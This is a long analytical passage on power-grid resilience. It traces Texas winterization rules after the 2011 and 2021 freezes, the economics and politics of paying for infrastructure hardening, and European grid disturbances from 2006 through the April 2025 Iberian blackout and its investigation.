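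Before 2021, the industry had no evidence of how large the losses could be. Unplanned outages in the 2021 freeze were more than four times those of 2011. But according to the 2011 report, many of the necessary fixes would not be unduly expensive. No standard required a generator to be always available, but ERCOT's reserves could not cover a third of the fleet failing in the same two days.

The case for voluntary best practice is the weakest of the three. Texas relied on it after 1989 and NERC did after 2011, and both times many plants froze in the next comparable cold. NERC dropped the proposed standard in 2013, although its president, James Robb, said in March 2021 that inadequately weatherized plants had been "a growing concern for us since 2012", according to S&P Global.

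It is less certain whether the standard would have prevented the 2021 blackout. It would not have covered gas wells, and by spring 2013 the drafters had narrowed it to closing a gap in an existing rule on emergency planning.

### Binding rules after 2021

Texas acted first, passing Senate Bill 3 after the storm, which required the Public Utility Commission to mandate weather protection at power plants and transmission facilities (ERCOT, *Weatherization*, 2026). Kezell's *2026 Summer Weatherization Workshop* (2026) reports that ERCOT, which inspects the work, had carried out 4,588 inspections by the end of last winter, and that the number of cases in which it gave an owner a deadline to correct a defect fell from 75 in the winter of 2022–23 to none in 2025–26. Kezell runs the programme and has an interest in its success, but the figures at least come from inspections rather than from companies'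 own statements that they are ready.

National rules took longer. Hart Energy reported that FERC has no jurisdiction over ERCOT, but that NERC's president believed his organization's authority over reliability extended to Texas. When FERC's staff presented the 2021 findings that September, its chairman, Richard Glick, guaranteed that the agency would not let anyone ignore or weaken the recommendations this time (Utility Dive (2021)).

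One standard, EOP-011, covers emergency operations. A version that FERC approved in 2023 required operators to minimize the overlap between circuits used for rotating blackouts and circuits serving critical loads such as gas facilities, according to S&P Global (2023). The other, EOP-012, covers the plants. Its first version, approved the same year, required enough freeze protection to run for at least 12 hours at a defined extreme temperature, but it let owners declare that a constraint prevented them from complying. FERC approved it on condition that NERC rewrite it so that owners couldn't use such declarations to opt out.

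Utility Dive (2023) reported that NERC's members then failed to approve a stronger draft in late 2023. IRC (2024), a council of the regional grid operators, considered the version that NERC eventually submitted too weak. Its American members unanimously asked for the standard to be rejected because of its exceptions and "low winterization bar", a request the council called "admittedly unusual". FERC (2024) ordered more changes, noting that the industry had known of the need to prepare since at least 2011.

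The third version, EOP-012-3, took effect on October 1, 2025. It gives owners 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to install new equipment, so some of the work could continue until late 2029, eighteen years after the 2011 report. Plants that open from October 2027 must be able to run at their extreme temperature when they open. Owners who claim a constraint must have it reviewed at least every three years, instead of every five under the previous version (Utility Dive).

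The extreme temperature is not especially low. For each plant, only 0.2% of hourly readings from December to February since 2000 have been below it. A winter has about 2,160 hours, so on average the temperature drops below that level for about four hours each winter. Because the calculation starts in 2000, it leaves out the 1989 freeze. The 2011 investigators had suggested a stricter standard, designing new plants for the lowest temperature on record. Power Magazine cites an engineer at the Electric Power Research Institute who found that Knoxville, Tennessee, spent about 25 hours below its extreme temperature in the storm of December 2022.

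The largest gap in winterization requirements is in the gas supply. NERC does not oversee gas producers or pipelines, so the 2021 investigators could only urge Congress, the states and other regulators to require them to prepare for winter. Texas's oil and gas regulator, the Railroad Commission, has adopted rules since 2021, but freeze protection for gas equipment remains voluntary in most of North America. In May 2026 FERC required interstate pipelines to publish more information about deliveries to power plants, but it left winterization of gas equipment out of the rule's scope.

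### How the fixes performed in later storms

ERCOT compares storms by a severity score and by the largest share of its generating capacity that was out at one time. The shares below, from Kezell's presentation, leave out wind, solar and batteries.

| Storm | Severity score | Peak share of capacity out |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2,886.5 | 33.1% |
| February 2022 | 323.5 | 12.6% |
| December 2022 | 763 | 18.6% |
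| January 2024 | 1,200 | 10.5% |
| January 2025 | 475 | 9.9% |
| February 2025 | 466.5 | 7.7% |
| January 2026 | 722 | 7.1% |

The January 2026 storm scored only a quarter as high as the 2021 storm, so it would be wrong to compare them directly. December 2022 and January 2026 look like a better pair because their scores are similar, and the share of capacity that failed fell by more than half between them. However, Vegas (2026), in *CEO Update*, gave the January 2026 storm a score of only 387, two months before Kezell gave it 722. ERCOT also more than doubled the scores of both 2025 storms between the two presentations but did not change the older scores.

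The January 2024 storm was more severe than the one in December 2022, yet the share of capacity out fell from 18.6% to 10.5%. This comparison does not depend on any revised score. The inspection programme was only in its second winter in December 2022 and had covered many more plants by 2024, so the timing fits the view that winterization helped. The figures exclude solar and batteries, so their rapid growth cannot explain the improvement.

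Solar and batteries matter more in explaining why Texas had no blackouts in January 2026. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that the operator issued no emergency alert and had no systemwide outages that month. The state's chief utility regulator called this proof that the reforms had worked, according to The Texas Tribune, which also noted that Texas had come to lead the nation in solar and battery storage since 2021. Analysts quoted in Latitude Media's *Armed with new batteries and winterized plants, ERCOT survives Fern* (2026) credited the whole mix of power sources.

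ERCOT had also increased its reserves and arranged backup fuel, which supplied about 340 megawatts when gas ran short. Demand was below the forecast because clouds kept some areas slightly warmer and many schools and businesses closed. Winterizing plants helped keep the power on, but nobody has shown how much it helped.

The storm of December 2022, which came before EOP-012, showed that regions outside Texas were still exposed. It took out 90,500 megawatts of generation in the eastern grid at once, and operators in the Southeast shed 5,400 megawatts of load. A joint FERC-NERC review found that unplanned outages fell sharply in the winter of 2025–26, and attributed the absence of planned blackouts largely to better preparation and power transfers between regions (Howland, 2026, *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*). Gas production in the lower 48 states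 dropped by about 13% at its lowest that winter, compared with 28% in February 2021.

Even so, Robb told Congress that January 2026 had been a near miss. Grid operators across the country declared 26 energy emergencies, and he warned that a larger, longer and colder storm might have had a very different outcome. Texas has not had such a storm since 2021. Its most severe storm since then, in January 2024, scored about 42% of the 2021 level, so the state's fixes have passed only a moderate test. *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC considers most generators prepared for this winter but still sees serious risks. Experts quoted in *How El Niño Could Affect ERCOT This Winter* (Trapnell, 2026) said the greatest danger for Texas is a long Arctic cold spell that raises demand while disrupting both power plants and their fuel.

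## Who pays for hardening

A rule that requires hardening does not settle who pays for it, and without a rule the owner decides whether to harden at all. When a power plant or data centre fails, its owner bears only part of the loss. Customers and neighbouring companies bear the rest, which economists call an externality. As a result, even a competent, well-informed owner may harden less than society needs.

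### Why owners spend too little

In an invented example, a plant has a 10% chance each year of a serious failure, which hardening would prevent for $500,000 a year. The failure would cost the owner $2 million in repairs and lost sales, and would cost everyone, including the owner, a total of $20 million.

| | Loss avoided | Expected benefit per year | Cost per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
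| Owner | $2 million | 0.10 × $2 million = $200,000 | $500,000 | Loses $300,000 |
| Everyone together | $20 million | 0.10 × $20 million = $2 million | $500,000 | Gains $1.5 million |

The owner declines to harden, and society forgoes a net benefit of $1.5 million a year. The owner would pay for hardening only if the chance of failure were above 25% a year, although society gains from it whenever that chance is above 2.5%.

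An incident can change the owner's decision without changing the costs. If a blackout convinces the owner that the yearly risk is 30%, the expected benefit rises to $600,000 and hardening looks worthwhile. After some quiet years the owner's estimate may fall back below 25%, and then the owner has no private reason to keep up the work. Texas plant owners let their winterization lapse in a similar way after 1989.

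### What a working plant earns in a blackout

In an electricity market, high prices during a shortage should reward owners whose plants keep running. *Reliability and competitive electricity markets* (Joskow and Tirole, 2006) explains why this reward disappears in the worst blackouts. During controlled load shedding, each extra megawatt-hour keeps the power on for some customers, so its value equals the loss they avoid. If the whole grid collapses, a plant cannot deliver its power and is almost worthless, however well its owner has maintained it. On August 14, 2003, most of the plants in New York's market disconnected, although the state had more than enough capacity to meet its own demand.

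Their model starts with an operator who schedules more capacity than customers need, because some of it will break down. If demand is *d* and the reserve is a share *r* of demand, the operator schedules (1 + *r*)*d*. The grid collapses if less than 1/(1 + *r*) of this capacity works. With a 25% reserve, for example, the grid survives if at least 80% of the scheduled capacity works.

Extra reserves cost money but make a collapse less likely. When there is capacity to spare, the best reserve for society satisfies

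*v* × *h*/(1 + *r*)² = *s*.

Here *v* is the value of a unit of power to customers, and *s* is the cost of keeping one unit of capacity ready. The probability density at the threshold, *h*, measures how likely the working share is to land very close to 1/(1 + *r*). As the reserve grows, the risk of collapse falls at the rate *h*/(1 + *r*)². The operator should keep adding reserves until the next unit costs as much as the expected loss it prevents.

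No single company has a reason to pay for reserves, because it gets the same grid whether or not it contributes. Joskow and Tirole therefore treat reserves as a public good and conclude that the grid operator must buy them or require electricity retailers to do so. The argument extends to hardening, since a plant that stays connected also protects every other plant's sales.

Knowledge Problem's *Is Network Reliability a Public Good?* argues that true public goods are very rare and that sharing a grid does not make reliability one of them. The argument partly holds for load shedding, because customers can buy different levels of protection. For example, a supplier can offer a factory a lower price in exchange for the right to cut it off first. But in a general collapse, only a customer's own generator or battery can keep its power on, regardless of its contract with the supplier.

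The externality argument does not easily explain Texas in 2021, because the grid did not collapse and the wholesale price reached its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a 500-megawatt plant would earn $4.5 million in one hour, far more than investigators of the 2011 freeze thought it would cost to winterize a gas plant. Owners therefore stood to gain a lot by keeping their plants running, yet many plants froze. Owners may have underestimated the risk. Some plants also depended on gas that never arrived, so winterizing them would have earned their owners nothing.

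### Putting a price on lost power

To decide how much hardening is worth paying for, regulators need to estimate what outages cost. The usual measure is the value of lost load, the amount customers lose for each megawatt-hour they want but do not get.

No single figure for the value of lost power is right for every outage. In an example from Joskow and Tirole, a person warned of an outage takes the stairs instead of the elevator and loses only a little convenience, but without warning the person may get stuck in the elevator. The value also depends on who loses power, for how long and in what weather, since an hour without heating is a nuisance but three days can be fatal.

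*Cost of Texas’ 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, by Golding, Kumar and Mertens, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates that the Texas blackout caused $4.3 billion in losses. It values a lost megawatt-hour at $6,733 for firms, based on the output they would have produced with it, and at $117.60 for households. Load shedding averaged close to 14,000 megawatts over 70.5 hours, or nearly a million megawatt-hours. Assuming that such cold comes once a decade, the paper concludes that Texas could justify spending up to $430 million a year to prevent another such blackout.

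The measures they considered cost less than that:

- Winterizing new oil and gas wells would cost $20,000 to $50,000 per well, or $85 million to $200 million a year statewide.
- Equipping all 162 gas-fired plants would cost up to $95 million in total.
- Giving gas facilities priority for electricity during load shedding might cost very little.

If the cost of the plant equipment is spread over ten years, wells and plants together cost at most about $210 million a year, roughly half the justified amount. That figure excludes interest and the upkeep of the plant equipment. If such a freeze came only once every 30 years, the justified amount would fall to about $143 million a year, which would cover the low estimate for wells but not the high one.

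However, the $4.3 billion is almost certainly too low. The household figure works out at less than 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, about what a household pays for electricity. At that rate, a home that normally draws one kilowatt would have lost only about $8 over the whole 70.5 hours, which leaves out burst pipes, contaminated water and deaths. Golding and colleagues also report early estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion for the storm's total cost to the Texas economy. Those figures are too high to use as the benefit of hardening, because they cover the freeze as well as the outage and hardening would not have prevented all of the damage. Chuck Watson, a disaster modeller, put the loss at up to $90 billion and thought preventive measures could have avoided about 90% of it, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Deep Freeze Could Cost $90 Billion in Losses, Modeler Says* (2021). If even a tenth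 of a $90 billion loss was avoidable, the benefit would be about twice the Dallas economists' figure.

### What voters reward

Governments can pay for hardening when owners will not, but elected officials have incentives of their own. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether the president's party gained votes in counties where federal disaster spending rose. They studied the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 across the country's 3,141 counties, leaving out Alaska's because the state does not report votes by county. For each county, they measured natural disaster damage, federal relief spending and federal preparedness spending in the three years before each election. They also accounted for lasting differences between counties and for nationwide swings in each election.

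Relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

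Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness reduced damage by more than $7 within one election cycle and by about $15 in the long run. The long-run figure is imprecise, because statistical error alone could put it anywhere from about $3 to $27. It is also an average, so the next dollar will achieve less if officials choose the best projects first. But even a $3 return would justify more spending.

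The same study found that federal relief rose in counties that had suffered more damage, but preparedness spending did not change significantly. The method removes nationwide changes, so it cannot detect whether a disaster prompted more preparedness across the whole country. Most of the programmes concerned floods, fires and emergency training rather than power grids. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that damage reliably brings money for prevention to the places that suffered it.

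Healy and Malhotra split relief into direct payments to individuals and shared benefits such as debris removal, and found that only the direct payments won votes. Prevention is nearly always a shared benefit, so voters may be ignoring it for that reason rather than because they object to prevention itself.

Later research supports a more hopeful view of voters. Bechtel and Mannino found that people with more exposure to disasters were no more willing than others to support preparedness spending. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports their conclusion that people oppose this spending because of missing or mistaken information about its advantages, rather than a lack of experience. If so, a disaster will not build support for preparedness unless someone also explains what it would have saved. In 2022, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that voters care about preparedness as much as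 relief and that legislators misjudge them, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

These results are compatible with the election data, because people can sincerely favour flood defences and still not know on election day whether the president funded any. Politicians who want credit for prevention therefore have to make it visible to voters.

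### Charging customers

In the invented case above, the owner would harden the plant if someone else, such as customers through their bills or taxpayers through grants, paid at least $300,000 of the yearly cost. The owner would also do it if fines or lawsuits raised the private loss from a failure to more than $5 million.

In Florida, electricity customers pay for hardening. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, the state's utility regulator ordered power companies to inspect their wooden poles regularly and plan how to strengthen their lines. In 2019 the legislature let the companies recover the cost of long-term storm protection through a separate charge on bills, so funding does not depend on another disaster.

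Hurricane Irma tested the programme in 2017. The regulator's review found that strengthened overhead lines performed better than ordinary ones, and that customers got their power back faster than in 2004 and 2005. Trees and debris from outside the companies' rights-of-way still caused many outages, which stronger poles do little to prevent. The comparison relies on the companies' own data, and the strengthened lines were not a random sample, since companies tended to start with those serving hospitals and other critical customers. Even so, Florida's programme has lasted more than ten years and worked at least partly under similar stress, which few of the fixes in Texas can yet match.

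### The fight over federal grants

Grants can fund hardening in towns that could never raise the money from their own residents. The largest competitive American programme for work done before a disaster is Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), which FEMA launched in 2020 under a 2018 law. Over its first four rounds, applicants asked for $15.7 billion, more than three times the $4.8 billion on offer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026).

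On April 4, 2025, FEMA announced that it was ending the programme, which the Trump administration called "wasteful and ineffective." Twenty states sued in July, and FEMA then told the court that it had not ended BRIC. In December a federal judge ruled that the administration had ended it unlawfully. The states returned to court in February 2026 because FEMA had given no timetable for restoring the programme, and on March 6 the judge gave the agency 21 days to invite new applications. FEMA (2026) opened the new round on March 25, with a July 23 deadline and $1 billion available.

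The delay affected Highlands, a New Jersey borough of about 5,000 people. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) describes the borough's $16 million plan for drains, pumps, wetlands and a basin under a sports field to hold back stormwater. FEMA had promised $12 million, nearly as much as the borough's annual budget, but Highlands had received none of it when the administration cancelled the programme. The borough then began breaking up the plan and looking for ways to fund the pieces separately, with little hope of completing them all.

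The programme was slow even before the fight. By late March 2026 FEMA had legally committed only 22% of the money for the projects it had selected since 2020, and just 51% even for the first round. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026), a blog post on a report by Congress's audit office, gives a median of seven to nine months for FEMA to review an application and award the money.

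The judge's ruling does not require FEMA to fund any particular project or prevent it from replacing BRIC with a different programme. FEMA has begun releasing money again. *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the agency was offering $400 million to reduce flooding and had awarded nearly $900 million in recovery and mitigation grants, while shifting more responsibility to local governments. In November FEMA approved more than $187 million for North Carolina, some of it for BRIC projects (WWAY, *FEMA approves more than $187 Million for North Carolina toward hazard mitigation*, 2026).

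### Making software companies pay

Software companies can often fix a fault for much less than it costs their customers to cope with it, which is a good reason to make the companies pay for failures. Their contracts usually prevent this. A cloud provider that misses its promised level of service typically owes the customer a credit on their bill. If an online shop pays $1,000 a month for hosting and loses $50,000 in sales during an outage, even a refund of the full month's fee covers only 2% of the loss.

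Delta Air Lines is trying to recover more through the courts. In October 2024 it sued the security company CrowdStrike over the faulty update that disabled Delta's computers that July, claiming more than $500 million in losses. CrowdStrike argued that its contract capped its liability at a tiny fraction of that sum. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let the main claims proceed, including one of gross negligence, a serious lack of care that can override such a cap. The US government has closed its investigation into Delta's disruption, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

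If suits like this succeed, software companies will have a much stronger reason to test updates and release them in stages. But a customer who expects full compensation has less reason to keep backups and rehearse recovery. CrowdStrike blamed the length of Delta's disruption on the airline's own systems. Liability also works poorly when the damage exceeds what a company owns, because a firm with $5 million in assets can lose only that much, even if it causes $20 million in damage.

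### When hardening costs too much

Regulated utilities can have the opposite incentive from the plant owner in the invented case. Their regulators usually let them charge customers for the equipment they build, plus a return on the money invested. If a utility earns 9% on a $100 million project and raises the money at 7%, it gains about $2 million in the first year, whether or not the project prevents many outages. Economists call this tendency to overbuild the Averch–Johnson effect. Tree trimming usually earns no return because it counts as a running cost, so a utility may prefer to bury a line even where trimming would prevent outages more cheaply.

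Some power companies can underinvest in hardening while others overinvest. A power plant that sells into a competitive market, as in Texas, has to recover the cost of hardening from uncertain sales. A regulated utility, as in Florida, can recover it from customers who have no other supplier, and a disaster makes it easier for the utility to win approval for large projects, including poor ones.

Some protection costs more than it is worth, even to society as a whole. Wind turbine blades with built-in heating can cost $400,000 per turbine, according to Golding and colleagues. Fitting them to all 13,000 turbines in Texas would cost $5.2 billion, about twelve times the annual spending they considered justified. Owners also cannot practically add these blades to existing turbines. Better coatings, cold-weather lubricants and de-icing drones would prevent most of the ice for less.

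The best grid in Joskow and Tirole's model has occasional outages. As demand approaches the limit of what the plants can supply, the operator first lets reserves shrink, accepting a higher risk of collapse, and then cuts power to some customers. Building enough plants to always avoid this would cost more than customers lose from the outages.

How many outages to accept depends heavily on the value of lost load. Suppose strengthening a line costs $200,000 a year and prevents 100 megawatt-hours of lost load. Using the Dallas economists' values, the benefit is $673,300 if the line serves firms and $11,760 if it serves homes. A regulator who relied on those values would strengthen a line to an office park but not one to a residential street, even though an outage in a hard freeze is more likely to kill people at home.

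## European grid disturbances from 2006 to the Iberian blackout of 2025

Most of continental Europe shares one synchronized grid, so a mistake in one country can cut off customers in several others. In 2006 a routine switching job in Germany split this grid into three parts, and load shedding prevented a Europe-wide blackout. The fixes that followed dealt mainly with coordination between operators and with sudden shortages of power. They did little to address excessive voltage, which caused Spain and Portugal to lose power in April 2025.

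### A ship on the River Ems

On the evening of November 4, 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a double 380-kV line so that a new cruise ship could sail down the River Ems to the North Sea. It had done this several times before, but UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, by the association of continental grid operators, describes a late change of schedule this time. E.ON Netz and its neighbours had planned the switch-off for 1 a.m. on November 5 and agreed to reduce power trading between Germany and the Netherlands for those hours. The shipyard then asked to start three hours earlier, when it was too late under market rules to reduce trading for the new time. E.ON Netz agreed anyway and did not tell its neighbours until 7 p.m. on November 4.

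E.ON Netz's staff wrongly assumed from experience, without a calculation, that the grid would still satisfy the N-1 rule. Much of the power shifted to a line that linked E.ON Netz to its neighbour RWE. E.ON's relay was set to disconnect this line at 3,000 amperes and RWE's at 2,100, but E.ON's dispatchers did not take the lower figure into account. At 10:10 p.m. they joined two sets of conductors in a substation, expecting the current to fall by about 80 amperes. It rose by 67 instead, and RWE's relay disconnected the line two seconds later. Other lines overloaded in turn, and within another 15 seconds the grid had split.

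The western part of the grid, from Portugal to western Germany, lost about 9,000 megawatts of imports, and its frequency fell to about 49 hertz in eight seconds. The north-east had a surplus of similar size, and its frequency peaked at about 51.4 hertz. The south-east was only slightly short of power.

Load shedding in the west cut off about 17,000 megawatts of demand, nearly twice the lost imports, because power plants also disconnected as frequency fell. Most of these plants were small, and many were required to stay connected only down to 49.5 hertz. About 60% of the wind power running in the west disconnected. More than 15 million households lost power, but operators rejoined the three parts of the grid within 38 minutes and restored normal service in less than two hours.

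### What became of the 2006 recommendations

The operators already had a common rulebook, binding by contract since 2005, but they were only starting to check compliance. Agence Europe's *Piebalgs to propose measures for enhancing cooperation between transmission system operators* (2006) reported that the EU's energy commissioner, Andris Piebalgs, promised proposals on cooperation between operators in December 2006. A 2009 EU law created ENTSO-E, a new association of grid operators, and ACER, an agency for energy regulators. It also provided for network codes, technical rules that bind companies across the EU. The main codes on running the grid came in 2016 and 2017, about ten years after the disturbance.

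| Recommendation by UCTE | What followed |
|---|---|
| Include neighbouring grids in N-1 checks, and run the checks continuously | Operators revised their rulebook, and an EU guideline made such checks law in 2017 |
| Agree on a common emergency plan that allows for generators disconnecting | An EU code on emergencies and restoration in 2017 |
| Coordinate security across regions | Operators founded the first joint centres in 2008, and EU law later made regional centres compulsory |
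| Build a shared real-time view of the whole grid | Operators set up a common display |
| Hold small generators, including existing ones, to the same requirements as large ones | An EU code in 2016, which applied mainly to new generators |

The grid split twice more in 2021. On January 8, a relay at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia disconnected equipment carrying a heavy flow from the Balkans towards western Europe, and the grid broke in two. The Croatian operator's N-1 checks had not included the loss of that equipment, so part of the 2006 problem remained. Containment worked better than in 2006, though it was also easier because the shortage in the west was about two-thirds as large. France and Italy cut off large industrial customers whose contracts allowed it, and the operators rejoined the grid in about an hour without general load shedding.

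On July 24, 2021, a wildfire in southern France disconnected the lines to Spain, separating the Iberian Peninsula from the rest of the European grid. Automatic load shedding stopped the fall in frequency, and operators reconnected the peninsula in about half an hour. Small generators had again disconnected too early. ACER reported that investigators had called on regulators, operators and owners to make sure that generators met security requirements that were already mandatory. Fifteen years after the 2006 disturbance, Europe could not count on generators to comply with them.

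On June 21, 2024, a blackout in the Balkans cut power to Albania, Montenegro, most of Bosnia and Herzegovina and part of Croatia. In hot weather, a line in Montenegro came too close to vegetation and disconnected. About 12 minutes later, a line between Albania and Greece disconnected for the same reason, and voltage collapsed. North American regulators had been able to fine companies for this kind of tree contact since 2007. Only Croatia, of the four countries, belongs to the EU, so the blackout is a weak test of EU law, but all four are on the same synchronized grid.

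A disturbance in the Czech Republic a year later also involved two events in quick succession. A broken wire disconnected a 400-kV line, and a couple of minutes later an unexpected drop in generation began to overload other lines, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). The N-1 rule offers little protection if the second loss comes before operators have adjusted to the first.

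### Small generators that disconnect together

Germany found that its own rules could make large numbers of rooftop solar systems switch off at once and destabilize the continental grid. From the mid-2000s, solar inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current, had to switch off as soon as grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz. By 2011 Germany had so many panels that a rise to 50.2 hertz on a sunny day could have cut off several times as much generation as the 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve that continental operators keep. Frequency had gone far above 50.2 hertz in the north-east of the continental grid in 2006.

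In 2012, without waiting for a blackout, the German government ordered grid companies to retrofit about 300,000 solar installations so that they would switch off at different frequencies or reduce their output gradually. Electricity customers paid through their bills, and the companies finished most of the work within about three years. In 2015 the government extended the programme to wind turbines and other small plants that disconnected too early at low frequency, as many had in 2006. The retrofit has lasted more than ten years, but no one can say whether it has prevented a blackout. It was not tested when frequency rose above 50.2 hertz in south-eastern Europe in January 2021, because Germany was in the other half of the split grid.

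The same weakness contributed to blackouts in Great Britain, which has its own synchronized grid and fixed the problem more slowly. On May 27, 2008, two large power plants failed within two minutes of each other. Small generators then disconnected too, and about half a million customers lost power. On August 9, 2019, after lightning struck a transmission line, a large offshore wind farm and a gas plant lost output. Several hundred megawatts of small generators also disconnected because the disturbance triggered relays meant to detect when the local network is cut off from the main grid. The total loss exceeded the operator's reserve of about 1,000 megawatts, and load shedding cut off more than a million customers.

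British engineers knew about the relays before 2019 and had begun to change the settings, starting with new and larger generators. The blackout that year sped up a programme that paid the remaining owners to change theirs. Britain and Germany both understood the problem, but Germany imposed a legal duty to fix it, set a deadline and provided the money years earlier.

### April 28, 2025

The Iberian blackout depended on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce it, while heavily loaded lines absorb it. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so operators have to control voltage close to where the problem is (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*).

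April 28 was mild and sunny in Spain. Wind and solar plants, mostly in the south-west, produced about 70% of the country's electricity, and Spain was exporting power. From 12:03 to 12:08 p.m., voltage and power oscillated about 0.6 times a second, which investigators traced to the electronic controls of a renewable plant. A slower, better-known type of oscillation followed from 12:19 to 12:22, in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe.

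Operators reduced exports to France and reconnected ten lines that had been out of use. This calmed the oscillations, but each line then carried less current and so absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage had dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 voltage was still within limits. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and Bialek describe the sequence that followed.

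| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones lose 208 MW. Local networks draw 317 MW more, partly because rooftop solar disconnects |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
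| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the Iberian grid has collapsed |

The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed voltage higher and caused the next. The sequence took 84 seconds. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

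### Why nobody could hold the voltage down

The expert panel that investigated the 2025 Iberian blackout for ENTSO-E published its final report on March 20, 2026. The panel found several weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage, rather than a single cause. Its simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

Spain relied on conventional power plants to adjust their reactive power as voltage changed. Only ten were doing so that day, fewer than usual, and few of them were in the south-west. One plant was out of service after a fire, and its replacement had not connected in time. Some of the ten also performed poorly. The rule required each plant to match its reactive power target at least 75% of the time but did not specify how quickly it had to respond. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026)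 points out that plants faced no economic consequence for failing to meet the 75% requirement.

Wind and solar plants could have helped control the voltage, but Spanish rules required them to keep their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less reactive power just as the grid needed them to absorb more. In Portugal, renewable plants above 1 megawatt help control voltage, and Bialek notes that the country had no voltage problem until Spain's collapse brought down its grid. This is good evidence that the rules mattered more than the amount of wind and solar power, although the two grids differ in other ways.

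About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time. In France, about half of the shunt reactors can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly.

Spain had left very little margin between the highest voltage it allowed on its network and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Its 400-kV network could at times run at up to 435 kV, while most of Europe stays below 420 kV. Generators had to remain connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some disconnected at lower voltages because their owners had set the protection too low, and Bialek notes that plants were disconnecting while transmission voltage was still below 435 kV.

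### Load shedding against high voltage

Load shedding contained the disturbances of 2006 and July 2021. In 2025 it worked as designed in both Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse. It responds to falling frequency, which by then was only a consequence of the lost generators. According to Bialek, it pushed voltage even higher, because the customers it cut off had been absorbing reactive power and the lines that served them became even more lightly loaded. However, the investigation found that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

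UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* points out that, in the panel's simulations, even much more inertia would not have kept Iberia in step with the rest of Europe. Inertia is the energy in heavy spinning generators that slows a change in frequency. A common explanation at the time was that Spain had too little of it, but spending on inertia alone would have addressed the wrong cause.

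### Earlier warnings

ENTSO-E called the blackout the first of its kind. The full cascade was new to Europe, but the underlying voltage problem already existed. A technical note by EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, describes persistent high voltage in Spain before the blackout, when voltage repeatedly exceeded limits and generators and customers were frequently disconnected. In slides on the blackout, Bialek (2026) wrote that the rise in voltage "was NOT unexpected".

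Spain's rule on voltage control dated from 2000, when the country had little wind power and almost no solar. Since about 2020, Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, had been seeking a new version that would let renewable plants control voltage too. The regulator, the CNMC, approved one in June 2025, less than two months after the blackout. The fix had already been designed before the blackout, which probably hastened its approval, much as the 2003 blackout hastened mandatory standards in the United States.

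Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents is also poorly suited to recording near misses of this type. It counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. On April 28, voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds, and the oscillations beforehand did not count as violations. A similar episode that stopped short of a blackout could therefore have gone unrecorded as a voltage incident.

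### The 23 recommendations

The panel made 21 new recommendations and amended two from the Balkan blackout investigation, which had ended only two months before the Iberian blackout.

| Subject | Number | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 8 | Generators respond to voltage, reactors switch automatically, Spain keeps to 380–420 kV, operators watch for rapid changes |
| Oscillations | 3 | Better damping, monitoring and shared models of the grid |
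| Generators disconnecting | 5 | Check protection settings, make small solar systems ride through high voltage, investigate every unexpected disconnection |
| Emergency defences | 3 | React to fast voltage changes, avoid shedding areas that are producing solar power, hold joint drills |
| Restoration | 4 | Test restart plants every three years, train together, keep communications working for 24 hours |

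Most of these recommendations need no new technology. But Power Magazine reported that the panel described them as "voluntary in nature" and had no mandate to monitor whether anyone carried them out. National regulators and the EU can make them binding, so they are at the same step of the learning loop as the American recommendations of 2004 were before Congress acted.

The investigation process had improved since 2006, when the operators investigated their own disturbance without auditing anyone. EU law now requires an expert panel after a major incident. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists a panel of 49 members, including regulators, led by two people from operators that the blackout had not affected.

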